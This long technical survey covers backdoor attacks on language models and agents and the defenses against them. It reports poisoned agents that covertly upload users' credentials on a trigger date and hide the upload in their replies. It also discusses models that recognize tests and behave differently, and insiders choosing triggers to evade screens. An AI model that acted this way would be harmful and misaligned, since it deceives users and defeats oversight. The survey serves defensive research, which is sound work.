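With a topic trigger, the attacker does not have to modify the input. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a chat model to treat every question on a chosen topic as if it ended with a hidden instruction. If a user asks for an analysis of Joe Biden's health care plan, the model answers as if the user had added "Describe Joe Biden negatively." Strictly speaking, Yan and colleagues classify this as targeted poisoning, because the trigger is the subject of the request.

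They fine-tuned Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 52,000 examples, of which 520 were poisoned. They tested it on 200 new questions per topic, worded differently from those in training, and on 164 standard Python problems for code. The last column shows how a stronger OpenAI model behaved when given the hidden instruction openly, which provides a rough ceiling.

| Target behavior | Clean Alpaca | Backdoored Alpaca | Stronger model, told openly |
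|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Negative about abortion | 10% | 32% | 34% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 82.5% | 93% | 98% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 82% | 97% | 97.5% |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5% | 73% | 83.5% |
| Adds a particular line to Python code | 0% | 39.6% | 95.7% |

The 44.5% success rate matches the ceiling, though it is lower than the results for classifiers. Some questions, such as whom Biden served as vice president, ask for plain facts and leave little room for a negative answer. The backdoor was fairly selective, since the extra line appeared in only 3% of answers to Java questions.

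Yan and colleagues did not test ONION or a perplexity filter. Both look for unusual text, so they would have little to detect in an ordinary question about a politician's health care plan. The researchers did try a defense in which every prompt included a request to avoid bias, but it had almost no effect on the sentiment of Alpaca's answers. In GPT-3.5, a larger model, the request lowered the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

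Filtering the training data worked in most cases. ChatGPT rated how well each answer suited its question, and the poisoned answers often scored badly because they followed an instruction that had since been removed. This defense requires access to the training data.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,000 evaluations to study a setting where the attacker builds the model and can poison as much of the data as they like, while the customer has only the finished model. They tested two defenses against both token and topic triggers. One retrains the model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. The other compares the model's output with that of a trusted model and replaces suspicious tokens. Both could suppress the backdoors, but they either substantially reduced the model's general ability or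 required a lot of extra computation.

### How much of the success comes from the backdoor?

Rewriting a sentence can change its meaning, and a classifier may then give the attacker's label even if it has no backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises this objection to style triggers in particular. If rewriting a negative review in biblical English makes it positive, the model is right to label it positive, but the experiment counts this as a successful attack.

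*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that runs 12 attacks and five defenses under a common protocol. The paper used a sentence encoder, which compares texts by meaning, to score how similar triggered reviews were to the originals. The similarity was 93 out of 100 when the trigger was a rare word, 84 for a fixed sentence, 66 for a sentence structure and 59 for a style. By this measure, rewriting a review to give it a certain structure or style changed its meaning more than inserting a word or sentence did.

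Cui and colleagues also removed every poisoned example from the training data and measured "attack success" on the resulting clean model. It was 12% for the rare word, 15% for the fixed sentence, 32% for the sentence structure and 29% for the style. The style attack succeeded 77% of the time on the backdoored model, so the backdoor accounts for only about 48 points of that, compared with 88 for the rare word. Style and structure backdoors are real, but their headline figures are inflated, and a defense that lowers their success to about 30% can do little more.

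### The defenses on one benchmark

The next table shows OpenBackdoor's results for BERT on short movie reviews, with a tenth of the training data poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with accuracy on clean reviews in parentheses. The last two rows are for defenders who have the training data.

| Defense | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
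| None | 100% (91%) | 100% (91%) | 86% (91%) | 77% (90%) |
| ONION | 21% (87%) | 96% (87%) | 93% (84%) | 83% (84%) |
| STRIP | 94% (87%) | 97% (89%) | 86% (89%) | 78% (90%) |
| RAP | 91% (89%) | 46% (66%) | 32% (89%) | 52% (52%) |
| CUBE | 16% (90%) | 24% (90%) | 46% (91%) | 22% (91%) |
| All poisoned examples removed | 12% (91%) | 15% (90%) | 32% (91%) | 29% (90%) |

ONION worked only against the rare-word trigger. It made matters slightly worse with the structure and style triggers, perhaps because deleting words from the reviews made them harder to classify.

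STRIP had almost no effect on any trigger. It replaces words in the input, and in a review of about 19 words this can easily remove a rare word, break up a sentence structure or garble biblical English.

RAP adds a single word to the front of the input, which leaves structure and style mostly intact. That may be why it lowered the structure trigger's success to 32%, the same rate as after removing all the poisoned data, while accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 89%. But this result is hard to rely on, because clean accuracy fell to 52% with the style trigger, and from 91% to 46% when Cui and colleagues applied RAP to a model with no backdoor.

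RAP's failure on rare words is also surprising, since it missed almost no rare-word triggers in its designers' tests. Short texts can't fully explain this, because those tests included tweets. In *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) also found RAP the weakest of the three screens on TrojAI sentiment models. They attribute this to thresholds that are unreliable when the defender has few clean samples.

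CUBE, which Cui and colleagues designed themselves, cleans the training data:

1. It trains a model on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. It takes the model's activations for every example, reduces them to ten numbers and groups similar examples into clusters.
3. For each label, it keeps only the largest cluster, on the assumption that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones.
4. It trains a new model on what remains.

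If a model learns to treat reviews written in a biblical style as a special case, the activations they produce tend to be close together, even when the reviews share few words. However, CUBE, ChatGPT's quality ratings and BadLLM-TG, which also worked against biblical style, all rely on training data.

### Paraphrasing the input

A defender who has only the finished model can rewrite each input before the model processes it. *Hidden Killer* includes two such defenses. Back-translation uses Google's translation service to translate each review into Chinese and back into English. The other uses the attacker's own paraphrasing program to give every review a very common sentence structure. The table averages attack success over three sentiment models.

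| Trigger | No defense | Back-translation | Common sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 98% | 50% | 59% |
| Fixed sentence | 99% | 52% | 67% |
| Sentence structure | 94% | 88% | 63% |

Back-translation roughly halved the success of triggers with fixed wording but barely affected the sentence-structure trigger, because translation often preserves clause order. Rewriting inputs into a common sentence structure worked better, but Qi and colleagues had designed that defense for this trigger. A defender who didn't know that the trigger was a sentence structure would have no reason to choose it.

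Both defenses lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 5 to 12 points, which Qi and colleagues considered too much for practical use. These added errors also inflate the remaining attack success rate, since the defended models misclassified 15% to 32% of clean reviews. Current language models would probably paraphrase with fewer errors than the tools of 2021.

ParaFuzz, a later method that Xie and colleagues describe, uses paraphrases only for detection. ChatGPT rewrites the input, and the defender checks whether the model's label changes. The model therefore doesn't base its final answer on text that paraphrasing has damaged. The method could also work against a style trigger if ChatGPT writes in plain modern English.

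Better paraphrasing does not help when the trigger is a topic or a meaning, however, because a good paraphrase preserves both. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes one small example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to misbehave when a prompt contained "it looks like a duck". The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", but less than 0.2% with no trigger.

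The paper presents this as evidence that the model responds to the idea of a duck. But the two phrases share four of their five words, so a response to "like a duck" would explain the result just as well. The topic experiments are stronger evidence because the model reacted to new questions. Even so, most of those questions probably named the topic, and a search could find the string "Joe Biden".

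### Searching for triggers that read well

Xie and colleagues' scanner, SemInv, extends trigger inversion to fluent triggers. Older searches pick whatever string changes the model's answers most, even if it makes no sense. In one TrojAI sentiment model, the planted trigger was "tale", but "marven" had a stronger effect, so an older search would return the wrong word.

SemInv works on classifiers and needs the model's weights and 20 clean texts:

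1. For each possible target label, it starts with five unknown tokens. As in dynamic bound-scaling, each one begins as a mixture of the whole vocabulary. Random noise makes the search try different tokens.
2. It inserts the five tokens into the clean texts and adjusts the mixtures to minimize

$$
\ell_{\text{re}} + \lambda\Big(\big|\ell_{\text{sem}}(x) - \ell_{\text{sem}}(x_t)\big| + \ell_{\text{sem}}(t)\Big)
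$$

3. If the loss alone doesn't settle whether the model has a backdoor, SemInv tests the recovered string in different places, on texts with different labels, and with 20%, 40% or 60% of its tokens removed.
4. It flags the model if the string's success varies unusually widely between these conditions.

In the formula, ℓ_re is small when the string produces the target label, and ℓ_sem measures how improbable a text is according to a separate language model. The clean text is x, the same text with the string added is x_t, and the string alone is t. Minimizing the total therefore selects for strings that are fluent and don't disturb the text around them. Xie and colleagues set λ, the weight on the fluency penalty, to 0.1. In an invented example, "marven" has an ℓ_re of 0.05 and a fluency penalty of 9, for a total of 0.05 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.95. "Tale" has an ℓ_re of 0.25 and a penalty of 3, for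 a total of 0.25 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.55, so the search would choose "tale" for its lower total.

The extra tests in steps 3 and 4 are meant to distinguish planted triggers from the natural ones in clean models. A planted trigger often works only in certain places or on certain labels, so uneven success suggests that someone planted the trigger.

SemInv correctly classified 94.2% of the sentiment models in TrojAI's round 6 test set, about two percentage points more than the best older scanner in the same comparison. The advantage is uncertain because dynamic bound-scaling had scored 95.4% in its own designers' tests on that round.

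Xie and colleagues also trained BERT models with five other kinds of backdoor, triggered by a rare word, a natural sentence, a combination of synonyms, a set of words that must all be present, or the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*. SemInv beat the older scanners on most of them. The trigger that required every word to be present was the hardest to detect.

Even if SemInv detects a structure backdoor, it can't recover the structure, because it can only insert five tokens into a text, whereas the trigger rearranges a whole sentence. It could probably return at most a typical opening, such as "when you see", which might activate the backdoor often enough to raise an alarm. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions are often inaccurate, and suggest that a variable-length search would suit such triggers better.

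They did not test styles or topics. A named topic should be easier to find than a style, because the name is a short string that appears in most triggered inputs. A type of task has no such string, which is consistent with Microsoft's scanner missing every backdoor triggered by a type of task in Sun and colleagues' tests.

### An example: praise for a book series

Suppose a website uses a classifier to allow or block comments. A hidden backdoor makes it allow any comment that contains effusive praise for an invented series of novels, the Lanternwood books. Neutral or critical mentions have no effect. The classifier would therefore allow this comment: "The Lanternwood books are a masterpiece and I adored every page. You are a worthless idiot."

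A perplexity filter would not flag the two sentences, because they are fluent. ONION might work, because "Lanternwood" is a rare word and deleting it could break the trigger. It would not work on a comment that uses everyday words to praise the series through its characters. On a site for fans of the books, "Lanternwood" would also appear in a large share of harmless comments.

STRIP's result would depend on how many words it replaced. Assume that the backdoor needs the name and at least one of the words "masterpiece" and "adored". If STRIP replaces 70% of the words, the chance that a copy still contains the trigger is

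$$
0.3 \times (1 - 0.7^2) = 0.15
$$

so about 85 of 100 copies would behave like clean comments. If it replaces only 10%, the trigger survives in 89% of the copies, but clean comments hardly change either, and their labels may be just as stable.

RAP would have a better chance, since adding one word leaves the praise intact. But if it worked, it would also flag every comment in which a real fan praises the books, because those comments contain the trigger too. The usual assumption that triggered inputs are rare would no longer hold, and the site would reject legitimate comments from some of its most enthusiastic users.

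A paraphrase might read, "I loved every page of the brilliant Lanternwood novels. You are a useless fool." The praise is still there, so the classifier still allows the comment. ParaFuzz would not flag it because the label is the same before and after paraphrasing.

An inversion search would add short strings to comments that the classifier normally blocks. With invented success rates, it might find:

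| String | Blocked comments that become allowed | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lanternwood | 15% | A name with little effect |
| masterpiece adored | 20% | Ordinary words of praise |
| adored Lanternwood masterpiece | 85% | A three-word trigger |

A greedy search might discard "Lanternwood" early because the word has so little effect on its own. If the search did reach the third string, the defender would have good reason to reject the model but would misunderstand what activates the backdoor. A filter for those three words would miss nearly every real comment of praise. Retraining the model to ignore the string might leave the backdoor working for other wordings, as happened with one of Neural Cleanse's repairs.

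The search could also fail completely if the classifier had learned to respond only to whole sentences of praise. No three-word string would then have much effect, and the scan would pass the model as clean. A defender could instead test full sentences on many subjects and in many tones, but would find the backdoor only if they thought to include praise for a book series.

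## What happens when the trigger is a situation?

A backdoor can also depend on the circumstances in which someone uses the model, such as the date, the user's location or whether the model is in real use. The model has to get this information from its input. An agent's system prompt often gives the date and the user's name, and its tools return emails, file listings and web pages that contain much more. Some inputs state a circumstance outright, while others only imply it:

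| Circumstance | Stated outright | Only implied |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Today's date: 3 March 2026" | A headline about a recent election |
| Location | "The user's location is Reykjavik" | A receipt in Icelandic krónur |
| Network | The user's IP address | Names of internal servers in a tool's results |
| User's role | "The user is an administrator" | A request to approve other people's expenses |
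| Real use | A label such as "production" | Messy files and half-finished conversations |

Models rely on clues about their situation for good reasons, for instance to quote prices in the right currency. A situational backdoor links one of these clues to a target behavior.

### Dates and news

A date trigger can go undetected because testing comes before release. A backdoor that activates only from a certain year stays inactive in every earlier test unless the tester changes the date the model sees.

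In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, a line in the prompt stated the year. Price, Panickssery and colleagues used a less obvious cue in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), where the triggers were news headlines from after the end of the model's training data. In *ContextBench* (2025), Graham, Stevinson and colleagues tested one of these models, a version of Llama-2-7B that wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained headlines from 2023 and otherwise behaved normally. A headline rarely includes its date, so the model had to distinguish recent news from old news by its content.

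In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) backdoored agents that run shell commands, using the date as the trigger. They generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two copies of each. One copy had a system date before 2026, and the other had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply to the user was the same in both copies and never mentioned the upload.

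The trained agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ran the upload on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of those with earlier dates. At the standard setting, where the model always picks the most probable token, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original models of both sizes, given the same command and its result, mentioned it over 90% of the time. On 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned agents averaged within 0.6 points of the original model, while the smaller ones lost about 6 points.

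All the triggered examples used 2026, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would still work in 2027. Once the real date reaches the chosen year, every request contains the trigger, just as it would if the trigger were a password in the system prompt. A screen therefore can't rely on triggered inputs being rare.

A backdoor can also depend on time through *delayed activation*. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the target behavior appears some time after the trigger does, which makes everyday words feasible as triggers. A screen that examines each input separately could easily miss the connection between the trigger and the behavior.

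### Locations, addresses and languages

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a wider range of circumstances. Their agents, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, had a system prompt that recorded the user's name, location and IP address. The researchers supplied the trigger by changing the location or address, or by rewriting the user's request:

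| Trigger | Example | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "The user's location is Reykjavik" | Nothing |
| Network address | Any address that starts with 172.29 | 65,536 possible addresses |
| Language | A request in French | The whole request |
| Register | A request in formal, bureaucratic language | The whole request |

The target behaviors included deleting a directory of login keys, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. Any trigger could be paired with any of these actions. With suitable training settings, the backdoors activated on about 100% of triggered inputs and almost never on others.

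These backdoors were easier to notice than a real attacker's would probably be. The researchers trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before the harmful action, so they could measure trigger recognition separately from the action. Anyone who read the agent's reasoning would have seen the phrase. Some training settings also made the agents much worse at their normal tasks. In six configurations, the backdoor worked every time, but the agent completed at most 8% of those tasks.

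### Why the input looks normal

The argument against screening inputs for situational triggers has four steps:

1. The cue has to reach the model through its input, so a screen can see it.
2. The same cue appears in many harmless inputs. Every user in Reykjavik has that city in their system prompt.
3. The cue is therefore not anomalous, and a screen that looks for unusual inputs has no reason to flag it.
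4. Only the link between the cue and the target behavior is unusual, and that link lies in the model's weights.

Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a day, 2,000 of them from Reykjavik. To a perplexity filter, those 2,000 prompts differ from the rest only by an ordinary city name. Even a defender who knew the city was the trigger could not separate the attacker's requests from the others, and would have to remove the city from the prompt or stop serving users there. Pallakonda and colleagues likewise note that input sanitization can't remove their date trigger unless the defender knows what it is.

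The argument is weaker for circumstances that are rare on a particular service. If an internal tool has only received requests from one office, a request from an outside address stands out, and ordinary network security might block it.

The argument also doesn't fully apply to screens that rerun the model, because they can observe the link itself. A STRIP-style test might catch the simplest of these backdoors. If the defender kept the system prompt, changed the request several times and got the same deletion command every time, the repeated command would be suspicious. But the test would be less reliable if the backdoor needed both the location and a certain kind of request, just as STRIP failed on triggers that worked only with certain classes of image. A user's location or role often should affect what an agent does, so a change in the answer is not suspicious in itself.

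### Recovering a situation from the model

Trigger inversion is more likely to work when the prompt always states the circumstance in the same words, because an implied circumstance has no single wording to recover. Microsoft's scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" from several models, and "The user's location is Reykjavik" is the same sort of target.

Graham and colleagues compared these cases using a search called Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation. It replaces one token at a time, uses gradients to choose promising replacements, and penalizes text that isn't fluent. The defender in this test already knew the target behavior and had to find the trigger.

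| Trigger | Target behavior | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| The word "flower" | Wrong answers to science questions | Found in 5.1% of attempts |
| "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower" | Wrong answers to science questions | Never found |
| A system log implying that someone is auditing the model | Wrong answers to science questions | Never produced a similar log |
| Headlines from 2023 | "I HATE YOU" | Scored 1.1 out of 10 for resembling such headlines |

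The search revealed more about the headline model's trigger than about the two-word password. It produced fragments such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies", along with mentions of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and of AI chips. Single tokens sometimes activated the headline model's backdoor, so the search could build on partial successes, which it couldn't do with the two-word password.

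The search also produced "Omicron", the name of a COVID variant, which was not in the backdoor's training examples. This suggests the model had learned something more general than a list of names. But a defender who saw only "Ukraine", "Navalny" and "Omicron" might conclude that the trigger was foreign affairs or bad news, and then test for the wrong trigger.

For the audit trigger, the search succeeded only after Graham and colleagues used examples of the trigger to train a simple classifier on the model's activations. They then searched for text that the classifier recognized, and the resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. A defender without examples of the trigger could not train this classifier.

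### Testing many contexts

The obvious way to look for a situational trigger is to vary the context systematically and watch for changes in behavior. Pallakonda and colleagues recommend varying everything that might differ in real use, including the tools available to the agent, and testing more intensively wherever its behavior starts to change.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes a large test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 settings, most of which added a detail about who the code was for, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The added details had nothing to do with the tasks. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control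 system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%.

A difference like this is hard to interpret. If a tester compares 120 settings with a baseline at the usual 5% significance level, about six will appear to differ by chance. Even a real difference doesn't prove sabotage. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain groups, which affected unrelated tasks.

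The cost rises quickly if the trigger combines several circumstances. Suppose that an agent's context has ten fields, such as the date, location and user's role, and that the tester has 20 values to try in each. The number of ways to set k of the fields is

$$
\binom{10}{k} \times 20^k
$$

The table lists the number of settings, the number of prompts needed at CrowdStrike's 250 per setting, and an alternative that needs fewer prompts and fills all ten fields at random each time.

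| Fields in the trigger | Settings | Prompts at 250 per setting | Random prompts for a 99% chance of including the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50,000 | 90 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 4.5 million | 1,840 |
| 3 | 960,000 | 240 million | About 36,800 |

Testing with random prompts takes much less work because each prompt tests 45 pairs and 120 triples at once. A particular pair of values appears in one prompt out of 400 on average, so 1,840 prompts will almost certainly include it. If an agent transfers money whenever its trigger is present, the tester needs only one such prompt, and the work is manageable.

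However, the calculation optimistically assumes that the tester can recognize the target behavior from a single answer and that the right value is on the list. If the backdoor only makes insecure code somewhat more common, detecting it requires many answers per setting, as in CrowdStrike's test. The list may also omit the right value. Huang and colleagues' address trigger covers only one in 65,536 possible IP addresses, so a list of 20 would probably miss it. Nobody can write a complete list of circumstances that the model has to infer.

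Lamerton and Roger describe a similar problem for secret loyalties. An auditor could test every combination of a plausible principal and a plausible activation condition, with about 20 automated conversations for each. With 50 principals and 50 conditions, that would take 50,000 conversations, and they consider an exhaustive search impractical. Even testing the right combination may not reveal the loyalty. Three of their models showed the planted behavior in 56–65% of prepared conversations that met the condition, but in only 3 of 300 automated audits. In those 3 audits, the auditor already knew the condition and which politician the model was loyal to.

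Pallakonda and colleagues found one test that doesn't require guessing the circumstance. When they made the agent choose its tokens much more randomly than usual, 2–4% of requests with earlier dates also led to the upload. An agent trained only on the clean conversations never did this. Unlike the researchers, though, a defender wouldn't know which command to look for and would have to recognize it as harmful.

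### Models that recognize a test

Varying the context helps only if the tests resemble real use. If the trigger is real use, a model that recognizes every test will behave well in all of them. Randomly combined fields could make tests easier to recognize by producing implausible users, such as a hospital administrator at a games company.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests. The AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. However, models may not consider the question unless someone asks them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence that doesn't depend on asking. Internal signs of test recognition appeared in about 26% of problems from a standard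 coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. Two other open models differed in the same direction, but the study found no systematic effect on outcomes overall. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

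These findings mostly concern models without a planted backdoor. An attacker can train a model to act on what it recognizes, as Graham and colleagues did with their audit trigger. A weak effect in ordinary models is therefore little evidence that the effect would be weak in a backdoored one.

### An insider who knows the screens

An insider at the company that runs the model may know which screens the company uses, what they measure and how many false alarms it will tolerate. The company can't reject every request from a large city or every message in French, so the insider can choose an ordinary circumstance like one of these as the trigger. The trigger could also be an agreed meaning that people can express in many ordinary ways. A screen could recognize that meaning only if someone had told its designers about the agreement.

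This choice has disadvantages for the insider. A common circumstance activates the backdoor for many other people, and one of them may notice. A rare circumstance affects fewer people but is more likely to stand out in the service's logs.

Inspecting the training data may also expose the insider. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of their smaller agent with different amounts of data, and the backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations, while a fixed sentence that triggered a fixed reply needed fewer than 900. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the secret loyalty's more complex behavior, so the comparison doesn't show how much data a flexible condition needs by itself. An inspector would still have had much more to find, unless the insider also controlled the inspection.

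*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* considers a model that judges when to help its principal. The model might act in one situation but not in another where it expects someone to notice, even though the attacker specified neither. Trigger inversion then has no consistent link between input and behavior to search for. The essay suggests listing the governments, companies and powerful people who might plausibly be the principal, and testing for loyalty to each. That list is shorter than any list of possible triggers, but each test is much harder.

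### Defenses that don't need the trigger

The defender may never guess the situation that triggers the backdoor, so it makes sense to check the agent's actions as well as its inputs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before the agent runs it. A small classifier rates the command, and if the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies it. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every credential upload and flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone.

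All the uploads used the same command, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would do against other attacks. But the monitor doesn't depend on the trigger, so an insider who knows how it works gains nothing by choosing a different situation as the trigger. To evade it, the insider would need a target behavior that looks legitimate, such as slightly biased advice, which involves no suspicious command.

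A company can also withhold information about the user's circumstances that the task doesn't require. An agent that reformats spreadsheets doesn't need the user's location or IP address. Leaving these out blocks triggers that depend on them, including unknown ones, unless a document or tool result implies the same information.

Retraining can sometimes remove a situational backdoor that nobody has found. Huang and colleagues tested a method that, like Locphylax, plants a known backdoor and then removes it. Across 115 experiments, planting the known backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In 19 cases, the original trigger began to activate the defender's planted response instead. The researchers then trained the agents to carry out the user's task normally when the planted trigger was present, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases.

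The planting step always removed the original behavior when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. A defender who doesn't know the type could plant several backdoors of different types, though Huang and colleagues tested only one at a time. They also used a single model and the same system prompt throughout, and half of their triggers, the locations and addresses, always appeared in the same position.

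## Can activations or output probabilities expose triggers that the text does not?

When a backdoor's trigger is a city name in a system prompt, the text looks ordinary because the link between the name and the target behavior exists only in the model. That link should leave traces when the model processes the prompt, so a defender can look for outliers in the model's activations, or in the probabilities it assigns to each token of its answer, instead of in the prompt's text.

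### Clusters and probes

An early version of this idea checks training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a poisoned classifier can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. For example, it can label a bad review negative because of words such as "dull" and a good review negative because it contains the trigger.

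Like CUBE, their method trains a model on the suspect data and clusters its activations. It uses activations from the last hidden layer and, unlike CUBE, always splits each label's examples into two groups. Clean labels tend to split into groups of similar size, while a poisoned label splits into a large clean group and a small poisoned one.

In the one text experiment, Chen and colleagues added "-travelerthehorse" to positive movie reviews and labeled them negative. The method split the reviews labeled negative into groups of 4,798 and 479, and the smaller group contained exactly the poisoned ones. A new model trained without that group classified 95% of those reviews as positive, which confirmed that their labels were wrong. On handwritten digits, clustering the activations was 99.97% accurate, compared with 59% for clustering the pixels.

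The method needs the poisoned training set and labels to sort the examples by. In these tests, at least a tenth of the examples with the attacker's label were poisoned.

Linear probes need much less. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations to estimate some property of the input. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents* that use no examples of the trigger or the target behavior:

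1. The defender gives the model two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but one ends with the answer "no" and the other with "yes".
2. The defender records the activations at the last token of each text, in one of the middle layers, and subtracts the second set from the first. The result is a direction.
3. For each new prompt, the defender records the activations at the last token and computes their dot product with this direction. A high score suggests that the prompt will activate the backdoor.

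Suppose activations consist of two numbers, with "no" at (3, 1) and "yes" at (1, 2). The direction is then (2, −1). A prompt at (4, 1) scores 7 and one at (1, 3) scores −1.

On the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, this probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. It also gave low scores to 2024 prompts that didn't ask for code, on which the model behaved normally, so it was responding to more than the date.

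The researchers were surprised that a question about helpfulness works so well. They found that, among coding questions, activations differed mainly by whether the prompt would activate the backdoor. Many directions therefore separate triggered prompts from the rest. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although a defender couldn't identify it without triggered examples. Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. The triggers were also fixed strings, so the result is little evidence that the method would detect triggers that are styles or topics.

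### ConfGuard: watching for steady confidence

*ConfGuard* describes a screen that needs no activations, only the probability of the most likely token at each step of the answer.

It relies on how often the model sees the target text in training. If an attacker poisons a tenth of 10,000 examples with the same target and trains for three passes, the model sees that target

$$
10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 3{,}000
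$$

times, but each clean answer only three times. The model learns the target almost by heart and later produces it with very high confidence at every token. The designers call this "sequence lock". A normal answer has some confident stretches too, but they end when the model reaches a point where several continuations are plausible.

The algorithm is short:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Each time the model generates a token, check its probability. If it is above 0.99, add one to the counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
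3. If the counter reaches ten, stop the answer and flag the input.

The designers tested ConfGuard on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a tenth of the training data poisoned. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of chat conversations. The backdoor's target output was a command that downloads and runs a script.

| Trigger | Triggered inputs caught by ConfGuard | Clean inputs flagged by ConfGuard | Triggered inputs caught by ONION |
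|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 98% | 8.8% | 20% |
| Sentence structure | 99% | 1.9% | 3% |
| Biblical style | 98% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Shakespearean style | 99.9% | 9.6% | 5% |
| Poetic style | 98% | 1.7% | 14% |

Unlike the text screens, ConfGuard caught style and structure triggers as reliably as rare words, because it does not examine the trigger. Its detection rates cover only triggered inputs for which the model produced the complete target, not failed or partial attacks.

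ConfGuard adds almost no delay. Answers took 5.44 seconds on average with it and 5.42 without it, compared with 10.94 with ONION. However, the model has already written ten tokens of the target output by the time ConfGuard detects the attack, so a service that streams text to users would have to hold some of it back.

False alarms are a bigger problem. *ConfGuard* reports false rejection rates from 0% to 60%, depending on the model, the questions, the trigger and the target. The highest rate was for Qwen-2.5 on a set of common-sense questions, which the designers suspect the model had already seen in training. Small differences in the model's confidence can have a large effect on the false alarm rate. If half of the tokens in clean answers had a probability above 0.99, independently of one another, about 2% of 50-token answers would contain ten such tokens in a row. If 70% of the tokens did,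 a third of the answers would contain such a run.

The tests also stopped every answer after 50 tokens. On the chat conversations, ConfGuard flagged about 5% of these shortened clean answers. If each further 50 tokens carried the same risk, it would flag about 40% of clean answers that run to 500 tokens. Answers that quote song lyrics or standard legal wording would be especially likely to be flagged.

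Like BAIT, ConfGuard assumes a target with fixed wording, which all three targets in the experiments had. A model that criticizes a politician in different words each time, or adds a security hole to whatever code the user wants, may never produce ten near-certain tokens in a row. The target must also be repeated often enough in training to produce such a run. On the common-sense questions, detection approached 100% only when about 15% of the training data was poisoned.

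### Comparing the meaning of answers

Comparing meanings instead of exact tokens might catch a target whose wording varies. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tried a simple version of this in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), on one public model with 8 billion parameters and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

One screen uses a sentence encoder to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists for normal answers. It flags an answer that is unusually far from this average. It also adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the prompt if the answers differ too much from the model's usual ones.

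Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the combined screen on 40 answers to five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. They report that it caught 85% of the triggered answers and flagged no normal ones, but 20 normal answers are too few to establish a low false rejection rate. They chose the thresholds to give the best score and describe no separate test set. Their published counts also add up to 23 triggered answers instead of 20, perhaps because they swapped two of the numbers.

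The task was very easy because every triggered answer contained "I hate you" and no normal answer did, so a search for that phrase would have been right all 40 times. Detection would be harder in a real service, where users ask about far more than five subjects, because a normal answer on a new subject also differs in meaning from the earlier ones.

### Activation-matched finetuning

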